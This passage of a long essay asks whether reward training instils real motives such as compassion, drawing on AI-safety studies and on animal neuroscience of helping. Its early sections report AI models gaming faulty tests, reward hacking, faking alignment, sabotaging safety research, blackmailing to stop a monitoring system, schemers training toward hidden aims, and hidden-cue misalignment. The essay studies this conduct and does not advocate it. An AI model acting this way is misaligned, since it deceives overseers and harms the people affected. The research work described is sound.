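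The reasoning seems to explain this. It mentioned the tests in half of the honest answers, included an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and identified one as wrong in 20 per cent. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 as 20. The model noticed the error, considered writing an exception to get round it, and then wrote correct code. Training on that answer reinforces writing correct code, but also thinking about how to satisfy a faulty test.

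The factor (1 − p) suggests why leaving out the instruction mattered. Such reasoning is already common when an instruction encourages it, so training on it with the instruction changes the model little. Without the instruction, the reasoning is less likely, and making it more likely requires a larger change. This also fits the results of training other models on the same answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot before the training. In every model, leaving out the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

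This was one small experiment on one kind of task, and the model learned by copying selected answers, only a simple relative of reinforcement learning. Readers asked what would happen if the researchers trained the model on the code alone, without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this would be very informative, since it would show whether the reasoning was responsible for the result.

Another reader pointed out that strengthening a line of written reasoning isn't the same as strengthening the computation that caused an answer. Training pushes a network towards whatever makes the same words more likely, and there may be an easier way to produce them than the one the network used. The two-motive learner has no other way to produce its behaviour. But a language model might write a comforting reply out of something like concern, get a high score for it, and learn a stock phrase instead of becoming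 more concerned. So the experiment supports the idea that reward strengthens what was active, but it doesn't show that this always holds for motives the model never puts into words.

### How much of this was known before 2022

Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might still teach the wrong lesson, said the result supported the view that reward reinforces the thinking that led to it. He wrote that before his 2022 essay, people mostly thought of reward as a sieve or a carrot and stick. He credited himself and Pope with recognising that a learner's reasons for acting control what it learns, and wrote that few others, except perhaps Byrnes, had considered this.

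Oliver Daniels, a reader, disagreed, saying that people had worried for years about systems that get high reward for the wrong reasons. The dates support him on this general point. The CoinRun paper, which first appeared in 2021, warned that training on the right reward doesn't guarantee the right goal. Its keys-and-chests game came from a suggestion Matthew Barnett made in 2019, and one of its mazes came from an idea Evan Hubinger published in 2020.

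Another reader noted that running to the right had earned the reward in CoinRun, whereas thinking about faulty tests did nothing to help GPT-4o-mini write honest code. Training strengthened that thinking anyway. Shard theory leads people to look for this kind of effect, and Turner's way of thinking suggested the experiment. Several readers thought he deserved credit for that, even if many people could have guessed the result once they knew the design.

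Daniels thought these arguments over credit distracted from a better question, which is how far a learner's early history determines what it becomes. In the two-motive model, the starting difference between w₁ and w₂ lasts forever unless training includes weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. If that proportion is 0.1 per cent, the difference halves about every 700 steps, whatever the rewards are. The learner that began at (0, 3) would gradually resemble the one that began at (0, 0). Pope's hope and the pessimists' fear both depend partly on details like this, which have nothing to do with the reward function.

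### The same cheating with permission

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let language models learn to cheat on programming tasks through reinforcement learning. The models also began to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research and pretend to go along with their training. The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct mostly didn't appear.

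Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. They then measured misconduct in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could gain more influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

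Models that learned to cheat without permission got overall misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36 in five training runs. Models that had permission scored very close to models that had never learned to cheat. However, a replication by Golechha and colleagues in 2026 found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts, which give this permission, in the models they tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the training.

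Where it works, inoculation prompting is strong evidence that the same reward for the same kind of act can teach different things. A model that cheats without permission may be drawing on what it has read about dishonest people, while one that has permission may be drawing on what it has read about following instructions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes training in roughly these terms, with a language model learning from text to simulate many characters and later training bringing out and refining one of them. Rewarding comforting replies could then strengthen either a character who cares about people or a charming salesman.

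This suggests that developers should try to set the starting point before giving any reward. Jose and Stastny tried this by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debates. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than those of models that had never seen the documents. The model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor guide to what reward would strengthen. The researchers suspect that the documents had strengthened the association between cheating and misconduct.

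*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also found that changing the starting point has uneven effects. The study trained models on documents about a charter of good conduct, then on examples of some of its clauses. The benefit carried over inconsistently to the other clauses, and it was smaller when the documents only described good conduct on those clauses without showing a model doing it. Nobody can yet reliably set the starting point, even though it matters a great deal.

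### When training favours wanting the reward

One motive active in training may be a desire for the reward itself. Turner thought this possible but not the default, and more recent work examines when such a desire would develop.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several kinds of system that would do about equally well in training. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something closely connected with it, such as being the system its developers choose to release. A schemer wants something else, such as future power, and earns reward to get through training with that aim intact. A kludge is a bundle of narrower habits, such as flattering users and exploiting particular tests, that together earn as much reward.

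Motives that produce the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, so reward alone can't determine which one grows. Redwood Research argues that a single goal may have an advantage because it applies in every task, so it gets reinforced more often. A schemer also needs extra reasoning, namely that it should stop earning reward if this no longer serves its real aim. Training never requires that reasoning, so the model might lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

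A compassionate system is at a disadvantage when a grader prefers flattery to honest comfort, because caring about the user will sometimes lead it to give up reward. Inoculation prompts may reduce that disadvantage, because a system that has permission to exploit a faulty test can do so without becoming dishonest.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up on the same theory, explains why the difference matters after training. A capable system that wants reward will look for new ways to get it when they become available, while a system with a set of habits is less likely to carry out an unfamiliar plan. According to the follow-up, the theory leaves out reflection, which may turn out to be the main influence on what AI systems want.

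*Physics of RL* asks how a rare motive could come to dominate. Its central idea is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose that a model thinks about the grader in a fraction q of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of A, and the others earn B. The average reward is qA + (1 − q)B, and policy-gradient training pushes the log-odds of thinking about the grader by an amount proportional to

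q × (1 − q) × (A − B)

Let A be 0.9 and B be 0.5. If the model thinks about the grader 1 per cent of the time, the push is 0.004. At 50 per cent it is 0.1, about 25 times as strong. A rare motive therefore grows slowly at first. Meanwhile, the model gets better at the task by ordinary means, and the push disappears once B also reaches 0.9. On a single task, this can easily happen before a rare motive becomes common.

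Training on many tasks favours motives that carry over between them. Skill at one task may be little use for another, so the model has to learn each separately. But if thinking about the grader carries over completely, a hundred tasks all reinforce the same motive, and it grows up to a hundred times as fast as it would with one task. In this simplified case, a motive that starts ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many tasks to overtake the others.

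The full model in *Physics of RL* allows for partial carry-over, and for tasks that differ in difficulty and resemblance. The amount of diversity needed for reward-seeking to win still forms a nearly straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales against how rare reward-seeking was at first. This requires that thinking about the grader brings an advantage on average, and that it carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do.

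Nobody has tested these scaling laws on real training runs. The model includes only two kinds of attempt, and in it ordinary skill doesn't help an attempt that aims at reward, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. The author suggests building small language models in which researchers could set the advantage and the carry-over themselves. There is already some reason to take the possibility seriously, because reward-seeking reasoning has appeared in actual training without anyone putting it there.

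A reader of *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, though it isn't reward-seeking. The same could be true of compassion. Concern for the user is relevant to a medical question, a letter of condolence and a request for help with debt, so varied training might favour it over narrower habits. But it would have to earn as much reward as thinking about the grader does. If graders never made mistakes, the two motives could earn the same reward, and both would stay about as common as at the start. Every mistake that a model can exploit gives an advantage to thinking about the grader.

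### What behaviour can reveal about motives

Tests of behaviour can separate two motives only in situations where the motives lead to different actions. By Bayes' rule, observing an action multiplies the odds between two motives by the ratio of the action's probabilities under each, so an action that is equally likely under both leaves the odds unchanged.

The learner that finished training at (2, 2) and the one that finished at (0.5, 3.5) both help 98 per cent of the time when watched, so the ratio is 1 and no number of watched cases can distinguish them. When unwatched, the first helps 88 per cent of the time and the second 62 per cent. One unwatched act of help therefore favours the first, more caring learner by 1.4 to 1, and ten in a row favour it by about 32 to 1. One unwatched failure to help favours the second learner by about 3 to 1.

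*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) used a test of this kind. Researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems with the answer given away by a hint in the prompt. The model's high score could have come from solving the problems or from copying the hint. When the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one, the model failed, which showed that it had been copying.

That was a good test because the researchers knew which cue to change, but often nobody knows which cue matters. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions, but when asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time. They also trained models on a mixture of ordinary conversations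 and code with hidden security flaws. With 20 per cent flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code. Without that cue, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent, even when flawed code made up 90 per cent of the training data.

Inoculation prompts had the same weakness. In several of these experiments, the prompts removed misconduct on standard tests, but the misconduct returned when a new prompt resembled the one from training, even if its meaning was the opposite. The problem was smaller when models trained on their own answers or when the examples included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic used the method. These models learned from fixed examples rather than rewards, so the rates may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But the experiments show that a model can pass many tests because none of them contains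 the cue that triggers its misconduct.

Asking the model is another option. After a Claude model attacked a real software project, the UK AI Security Institute recreated the situation with simulated tools. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added evidence to the model's notes that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four such additions, Claude Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Even with sixteen, it went on attacking in every run they observed. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people.

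So a model may be able to recognise harm without this changing what it does. In the small model, c may be 1 while w₁ is close to zero. Alternatively, the consideration may be inactive during the task, so that c is in effect 0 until someone asks about it. Either way, a correct answer about suffering is weak evidence of compassion.

Even a learner that reliably helps when it believes nobody is watching might do so out of habit, or because it expects thanks later. Testing for habit requires a situation where the habit doesn't apply, and testing for expected thanks requires one where no thanks can follow. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most current methods describe how models behave in familiar situations, and that researchers need evidence that can separate rival motives. Some of that evidence is too dangerous to collect, such as whether a powerful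 system would take control if given a real opportunity, so developers have to judge from situations in which it has much less to gain.

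## What biology shows about how helping is rewarded

In animals, researchers can silence or stimulate particular brain cells and see whether the animal still helps, so they don't have to rely on behaviour alone. These experiments can't establish that a rat helps for the other's sake, but they can show what makes helping rewarding, which Pope and Byrnes also disagree about. The reward might depend on the helpful act and its visible results, on a cue from the other animal, such as a squeak, or on the helper's own inner state. Pope's 2022 remark allowed only for acts and cues, while Byrnes thinks inner states matter too.

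### Rats that free trapped cagemates

*Helping a cagemate in need* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011) reports the best-known experiment. A free rat was put in an arena with its cagemate, which was shut inside a narrow tube. The free rat could open the tube by tipping over a door, but nobody trained it to do so or rewarded it with food. By the end of 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats regularly opened the door within minutes. In the control groups, where the tube was empty or held a toy rat, only 5 of 40 rats learned to open it.

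The rats may simply have wanted company, as Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had tried to rule this out by making the tube open into a separate compartment. Nine rats kept freeing their cagemates for about a month, but stopped opening the door when the tube was empty. But these rats had already spent 12 days in the original arena, where the cagemate came out beside them, so they may have first learned to open the door for company.

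In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) kept the rats apart after every release, starting on the first day. Five of eight rats freed a cagemate and four of eight freed a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, but none of the eight rats with an empty tube learned to open it. If a trapped companion made no difference, there would be a less than 1 per cent chance that all nine openers were among the 16 rats that had one. In a second group, 31 of 56 rats became openers.

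So rats will help even when it doesn't bring them company, though company may still add to the motive. About 70 per cent of rats help in the original version, compared with roughly half when the animals stay apart. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior* also reports that rats that helped were more sociable than those that didn't.

Something about the release was rewarding, because the more often rats had opened the door, the more likely they were to open it again. They did so even though the two animals moved further apart afterwards. Perhaps seeing the other rat get out was rewarding in itself, or perhaps the helper felt relief. In 2011, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that the rats were acting to end distress, but couldn't tell whether the distress was the trapped rat's or the helper's own. They doubted that the rats only wanted to stop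 the alarm calls, since these occurred in just 15 per cent of the sound recordings.

A later experiment suggests that the helper's own state matters. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016), Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues gave free rats midazolam, which reduces anxiety. The rats freed their cagemates less but still opened the tube readily when it held chocolate, so the drug hadn't just made them sleepy or clumsy. Distress can also hinder helping. The researchers measured the rise in corticosterone, a stress hormone, in rats that watched a trapped cagemate they couldn't free. The rats with the largest rises helped least in later sessions.

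Other laboratories have confirmed that rats free one another, but not that they value this as highly as food. In 2011 the rats opened a tube holding a cagemate about as quickly as one holding chocolate, and left their cagemates an average of 1.5 of the five chocolate chips. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained rats to open the door. These rats opened it faster and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, but according to *Pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) release their trapped and distressed owners*, they were slower and less reliable than when it held food. In a 2020 replication, *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, most rats freed their companions but then kept opening the tube when it was empty, which looks more like a habit.

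To look for the source of the reward, Ruzal and colleagues also temporarily suppressed activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Rats that already knew how to open the door kept opening it, and five of eight beginners learned to open it even though the region was suppressed in several early sessions. However, the beginners spent less time sniffing and following the rat they had freed. This suggests that the wish for company and the wish to free a trapped rat depend on partly different circuits. But the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and rats that helped more had more active cells in one part of the accumbens.

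### Fear and comfort that pass between animals

Rats and mice also respond to another animal's distress when they can do nothing about it. In a common experiment, one animal watches another get electric shocks to the feet. The observer receives no shock but freezes, as rodents do when afraid. In 2010 Daesoo Jeon and colleagues found that observer mice froze again the next day when they returned to the box where they had watched.

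Here the observer learned to fear a place, and the punishment was another animal's reaction. No action earned a reward. According to *Pro-social preference in an automated operant two-choice reward task*, observers seem to freeze more if they have been shocked themselves. An animal that has squealed in pain has had a chance to connect squeals with pain, so some of its fear on hearing them may be learned. Byrnes's predictors would learn this connection, but ordinary conditioning would also produce it, without any circuit that detects thoughts about others.

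Shared fear can also prevent harm. In 1959 Russell Church taught rats to press a lever for food, then set the lever to shock a neighbouring rat. The rats pressed it less, and *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* infers that they found the other rat's pain unpleasant. That may be so, but a rat too frightened to move will also stop pressing.

Fright doesn't explain comforting as easily. Prairie voles are small rodents that form lasting pairs. In 2016 James Burkett, Larry Young and colleagues separated paired voles, gave one of each pair mild shocks out of its partner's sight, and then reunited them. The partner groomed the shocked vole more than it did after a separation without shocks. *A narrative review on oxytocin* reports that the comforting vole also matched the other's fear, anxiety and bodily stress. The behaviour depended on oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal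 in the brain. *Role of oxytocin in the control of stress and food intake* locates the relevant receptors in the anterior cingulate, part of the cortex.

Comforting involves serotonin as well as oxytocin. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reduced comforting in a related vole species by silencing cells that send serotonin to the same part of the cortex. In both species, a distressed partner nearby triggered the comforting. Since the comforting vole shares its partner's stress, grooming may end its own unpleasant state, but these experiments don't establish whether grooming is rewarding.

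### Mice that tend unconscious companions

Several groups reported in 2025 that mice react strongly to a companion under anaesthetic. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* that mice sniff and groom the unconscious animal, then bite its mouth and pull its tongue. Smithsonian magazine's *lab mice appear to offer first aid care to their unconscious companions* reports that the mice pulled the tongue in more than half of cases and, when researchers had put a harmless object in the animal's mouth, removed it 80 per cent of the time. The treated animals woke sooner. The helpers had never met an unconscious mouse, so earlier rewards for tongue-pulling can't explain their behaviour.

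Researchers disagree about what the mice are doing. In OPB's *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* (2025), Burkett, who ran the vole experiment, attributes the behaviour to an altruistic impulse. Ben-Ami Bartal and Peggy Mason, who had worked together on the original rat experiment, interpreted the results differently in Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation*. Ben-Ami Bartal saw them as a sign of an inborn, automatic circuit for helping others. Mason thought the unresponsive animal disturbed the mice, but that they were only investigating it.

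In *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, Arakawa (2025) noticed that the unconscious mice were lying on their backs, a position mice rarely take. Dead mice on their backs got the same treatment, but sleeping mice on their bellies got little. Arakawa suggests that the odd posture and open mouth prompt ordinary grooming, which happens to clear the airway. He adds that anyone who interprets this behaviour as kindness should also be prepared to interpret cannibalism as murder, since cannibalism is common in stressed mice.

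Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice*, found that mice licked unconscious companions far more than dead ones. Mice that could see an unconscious companion but not reach it had raised levels of the stress hormone corticosterone, and a drug that blocks the stress response made mice slower to approach and reduced licking. Mice also avoided places where the researchers had switched on an oxytocin pathway from the hypothalamus to the central amygdala, a region involved in emotion, which suggests that activating the pathway is unpleasant. Licking lowers the helper's stress, so its reward may be relief. That reward would depend on the helper's inner state, but the helper would be acting to make itself feel better, as in personal distress.

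### A circuit that makes care rewarding

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, identified a brain pathway that seems to carry a pleasant signal. They injected a painful ingredient of bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where it couldn't lick itself. Its cagemate groomed it and licked the sore spot, mostly during the first five minutes. A local anaesthetic at the injection site reduced this care. A second hurt cagemate, introduced half an hour later, got about as much care as the first, so tiredness alone doesn't explain why the helper's care had dropped off.

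The pathway starts in the hypothalamus, where cells release vasopressin, a close chemical relative of oxytocin. Vasopressin activates cells in the central amygdala, and these send signals to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. The amygdala cells became active as soon as the helper investigated a companion in pain, and more active when grooming began. Removing them reduced care. Stimulating the last part of the pathway with light made mice groom their companions. When alone, the mice chose to stay where the stimulation occurred, so activity in this pathway is rewarding in itself.

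This is evidence against Pope's claim that reward circuitry can reward only actions. Here a circuit responds to a companion's pain before the helper acts, and it leads directly to the region that contains the dopamine neurons. Stimulating the pathway also kept corticosterone near normal in mice that watched a hurt companion from behind a divider and couldn't help. A behaviourist could answer that the mice could still see, hear or smell the companion's pain, so the reward depended on an outward cue. The effect also came from artificial stimulation, and *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on the experiment, says only that the reward "may support" repeated care.

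Stimulation also made mice groom companions that weren't in pain, and lick the air when there was no companion, which looks more like a reflex than concern. Byrnes's proposed circuit would have to respond to the thought of a friend who isn't there, which is more difficult. In all these experiments the suffering animal was close by, so they support the idea of inborn social rewards but don't test that part of his theory.

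They also don't support the idea of a single circuit behind all forms of care. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, mice without the gene for oxytocin looked after hurt companions normally, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, such mice licked unconscious companions less. Upbringing matters too. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* describes mice that grew up alone after weaning. As adults, they sniffed stressed companions as much as other mice did, but didn't groom them more than calm ones. Whatever inborn circuits these mice had, they seem to have needed social experience to care for stressed companions as well as take an interest in them.

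### A disgusting taste that became attractive

Care can appear without practice, and the salt experiment that Pope discussed suggests that motivation doesn't have to come from past rewards. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published the experiment in 2013, and *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) summarises it. A lever appeared just before rats received disgustingly salty water, and pressing it did nothing. The rats kept away from the lever until an injection made their bodies react as if they badly needed salt. They then approached, sniffed and nibbled it straight away, before they had tasted salt again.

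A learner that only stores the average of past rewards can't do this. Suppose that the lever's stored value is −0.9. The injection doesn't provide any new experience of the lever, so there is no reward prediction error and the value stays at −0.9. The rats' behaviour makes sense if the brain calculates the value afresh each time:

value of the lever = how strongly it predicts salt × what salt is worth to the body now

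If the prediction is 0.9, the value in a normal rat is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. When the rat's body needs salt, the second factor becomes +1, so the value immediately becomes 0.9.

So the brain can attach a motive to something an animal has learned about, even if it has never rewarded an action towards that thing. This weakens Pope's inference that if reward circuitry can't contain compassion, it can only reward actions. Something similar happens with parental care. Female rats that have never been pregnant usually avoid newborn pups at first, but the hormones of late pregnancy make pups attractive, so a first-time mother looks after them without having learned that doing so is rewarding.

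But salt has its own taste receptors, and pups have a distinctive smell and call. The experiment shows that an inborn circuit can act through a learned cue when the cue predicts one of the circuit's own signals, but not that a friend's unhappiness has such a signal. Byrnes's theory proposes one, but it is still a conjecture.

### Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian helping

Gęsiarz and Crockett divide helping into three kinds, according to the brain system that produces it. Goal-directed helping relies on predicted results. For example, someone sees that a neighbour has locked herself out, works out that a ladder would get her in, and fetches one. If the neighbour then finds her key, the helper puts the ladder back. Habitual helping repeats what has worked before in similar situations, whatever the result this time. Pavlovian helping is an inborn reaction to a cue, or to something that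 has come to predict that cue.

A standard test for habit is to take away the reward's value and see whether the behaviour continues. Rats that have recently learned to press a lever for sweetened water stop pressing if the experimenters make the water nauseating. After long training, they keep pressing even though they no longer want the drink. By this standard, the rats that kept opening an empty tube in the 2020 study had formed a habit, while those that stopped in the 2011 study were probably pursuing a goal, though that goal may have been their own relief.

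Pavlovian reactions are inflexible in another way. In an experiment called negative auto-maintenance, animals learn that a signal comes before food and start to approach the signal. The experimenters then withhold the food whenever an animal approaches. Animals may keep approaching for thousands of trials, even though they lose food by doing so. But unlike habits, Pavlovian reactions change at once with the state of the body, as the salt experiment showed. The mice that licked the air during stimulation may have been showing a Pavlovian reaction.

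With this division, reward for outward acts explains habits of helping well. A child who gets a smile for sharing will tend to share again, and after enough smiles may share without thinking. But a habit of sharing isn't concern for the person who benefits. Compassion as defined here is closest to goal-directed helping where the goal is the other person's relief, and someone who helps this way must already care about that relief. Gęsiarz and Crockett point out that the goal-directed system can pursue any goal, selfish or not. Their theory therefore describes how people act on compassion better than it describes how they come to have it.

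They also discuss a case in which simple rewards fail. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or exploit the other. Cheating always brings a higher payoff in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate throughout. Simple learning algorithms that repeat whatever has been rewarded become less cooperative over time, whereas people become more cooperative. The material payoffs aren't enough by themselves, but in simulations the algorithms reliably learned to cooperate if cooperating was more satisfying than taking advantage of the other player. Some of that extra satisfaction could come from learned norms of fairness, as Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest, and some from inborn social rewards.

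Gęsiarz and Crockett allow that some inborn circuits may specialise in helping, but think these would feed into the general-purpose systems or be part of them. That is compatible with both theories. A circuit like the one in Geng and colleagues' mice could make a companion's recovery rewarding, and an animal could then find new ways to bring it about through ordinary learning.

### What blindness and psychopathy show

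If inborn social rewards matter this much, small changes to them might change people's values a great deal. Pope's evidence against this was that people born blind still grow up with human values. Blindness shows that no visual trigger is essential, but it changes the information that reaches the reward circuitry rather than the circuitry's rules. A blind child still hears laughter and crying, feels hugs, and finds these as pleasant or unpleasant as other children do. On Byrnes's account, voices and touch can train the predictors that faces would otherwise have trained. Both theories predict that blind people will be compassionate, so their compassion doesn't favour either. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, became a lifelong campaigner for disabled people, so even touch may be enough for compassion to develop in a child who has had an ordinary first year and a half.

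A better test would be to study people who receive the usual information but find it less rewarding or less upsetting. People with psychopathy may fit this description. They show little concern for others or remorse for hurting them, though many understand perfectly well what others feel. About 1 per cent of adults have psychopathy according to the strictest standard test. In 1997 James Blair and colleagues showed prisoners pictures of distressed people. Those with psychopathy sweated less than the others, but reacted about as strongly to threatening pictures.

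In the formula for Byrnes's circuit, lowering arousal from 0.8 to 0.1 while keeping everything else the same changes the reward for thinking of a sick friend from −0.50 to 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.06. That gives little reason to visit. Pope's theory can explain psychopathy in a similar way. If a baby brother's crying doesn't bother his sister, stopping it brings her no relief, and the thought that he is upset gets little reinforcement. So psychopathy doesn't settle whether the circuits respond to thoughts or to sounds, but it does suggest that compassion depends on some inborn social reactions being strong enough.

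In the other direction, Geng and colleagues cite brain scans of unusually altruistic people, whose amygdala tends to be larger than average and to react more strongly to signs of distress. Their own experiment, in mice, was more controlled. Normal mice spend more time near a cagemate in pain than near a comfortable one. Deleting the gene for one vasopressin receptor was enough to make mice avoid the cagemate in pain, although their general sociability, anxiety and sensitivity to pain were normal. However, deleting a gene is a bigger change than most of the differences between people.

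### Callous traits and Miller's critique

Differences in callousness run in families, and twins help to show why. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins on average share half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins are equally affected by growing up together, a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences, is

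heritability = 2 × (similarity of identical twins − similarity of fraternal twins)

If a trait's correlation is 0.65 in identical twins and 0.35 in fraternal twins, for example, doubling the difference gives a heritability estimate of 60 per cent. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues used a related method on 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales. They attributed 67 per cent of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genes, and found no effect of the twins' shared home.

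Heritability describes differences between people, so this result doesn't mean that two thirds of compassion is inborn. Genes that everybody shares don't produce differences. People have two legs because of their genes, for example, but most people with fewer have lost one through injury or illness. Genes may also affect callousness in many ways, such as through reward circuitry, fearlessness or how quickly a child learns from punishment.

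Upbringing can also change the outcome. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 families with adopted children. Children whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous at 27 months, even though the children had little or no contact with these mothers. This link was much weaker when the adoptive mother used a lot of praise and other positive reinforcement. The result supports Pope's view, since praise rewards outward behaviour. But warm parents may differ in other ways too, and the researchers measured the toddlers' behaviour rather than their motives.

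Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticised shard theory in 2022. He took the theory to mean that genes set up a few simple rewards before birth and that experience shapes the rest. If so, he argued, genes should influence people less as they grow up, but the heritability of most psychological traits increases with age. He also pointed to brain-imaging studies that found that genes influence the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex.

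Byrnes replied that if people have different inborn rewards, heritability should rise with age. A child whose rewards make authoritarian politics appealing may never come across it at home. By adulthood she will have met many more people and ideas, and had time to find the ones that suit her. Byrnes also thinks genes determine the large-scale wiring of the cortex, while the fine connections that store particular ideas are learned. Pope was surprised that Miller took shard theory for a blank-slate view. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and said the theory is mostly about how genes produce that variation.

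Miller also objected to Turner's argument that the genome can't locate a learned concept. He wrote that genes can build a heart or retina without scanning a finished one, because natural selection keeps whichever variants happen to work, and that if Turner's argument were sound, complex organs couldn't evolve either. Pope answered that the argument only limits the possible mechanisms, much as chemistry limits what can happen in a cell. This answer is convincing but incomplete. A retina forms in a predictable place, and the idea of a sick friend presumably doesn't, but natural selection could also have kept a mechanism that gets round this obstacle, such as Byrnes's predictors, without anyone working out in advance where the idea would be.

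Miller thought that the question of mechanism had crowded out the more useful question of what problem a trait evolved to solve. A researcher who assumes that jealousy is learned, for example, may never ask why sexual jealousy differs from jealousy over resources. Assuming that compassion is learned could lead researchers to overlook similar questions. If compassion evolved from the care of offspring, as Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues suggest, it should respond most strongly to small, helpless and familiar individuals. People roughly fit this pattern, but a theory based on smiles and crying would predict much the same.

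### Reversing AlphaZero's reward

The variation among people is small compared with the differences between possible reward functions. Byrnes illustrated this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It gets a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. After training, it can judge positions so subtly that fully describing its preferences would take millions of bits. But if its programmers swap only the 1 and the −1, the same training produces a program that is superhumanly good at losing.

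Byrnes was answering a commenter who thought that most human values are learned, so the details of people's inborn rewards matter little. He agreed that the reward function is far simpler than the values that grow from it. He estimated that the function would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code, though in another discussion he said it might take thousands. AlphaZero shows that a simple reward function can still determine a learner's goals.

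The commenter replied that reversing the reward is an extreme change, and that brains probably tolerate milder ones. AlphaZero's own rewards can illustrate this. Suppose that a draw is worth d instead of 0, and that the program can either accept a draw or play on, with a probability w of winning and otherwise a loss. Playing on is worth w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, so the program should play on if

w > (1 + d) / 2

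With d at 0, the program plays on when its chance of winning is above 50 per cent. Raising d to 0.2 moves the threshold to 60 per cent, which makes it a little more cautious. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't affect its choices, since 10, −10 and 0 favour the same moves as 1, −1 and 0. A learner's behaviour can therefore be very sensitive to some changes in its rewards and barely affected by others. The size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect either, because in the three-state example of means and ends, a slight error in the reward led to the worst possible behaviour.

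The commenter also argued that if a simple reward function produces human values, developers should be able to find one that works, and AI systems should be less likely to pretend to share those values. When Byrnes asked him to write one down, the commenter said he would leave that to the people who build the systems, and that his argument only required that a simple solution exist. But the reward for losing at chess is as simple as the reward for winning, and in Byrnes's proposed circuit, changing one sign turns sympathy into pleasure at another person's pain.

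## Whether human kindness is for others' sake and outlasts its rewards

Pope's argument depends on people becoming compassionate, not just helpful. If people helped only to calm themselves down or win approval, human childhood would be an example of crude rewards producing selfish motives. The argument also depends on compassion lasting after the rewards stop, because the main fear about powerful AI systems is what they will do once nobody can reward or punish them.

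### Lincoln and the piglets

According to an old newspaper story, Abraham Lincoln once told a fellow passenger on a coach that everybody acts out of selfishness. Soon afterwards they heard a sow squealing because her piglets were drowning. Lincoln stopped the coach and pulled the piglets out. He said this was selfish too, since he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there.

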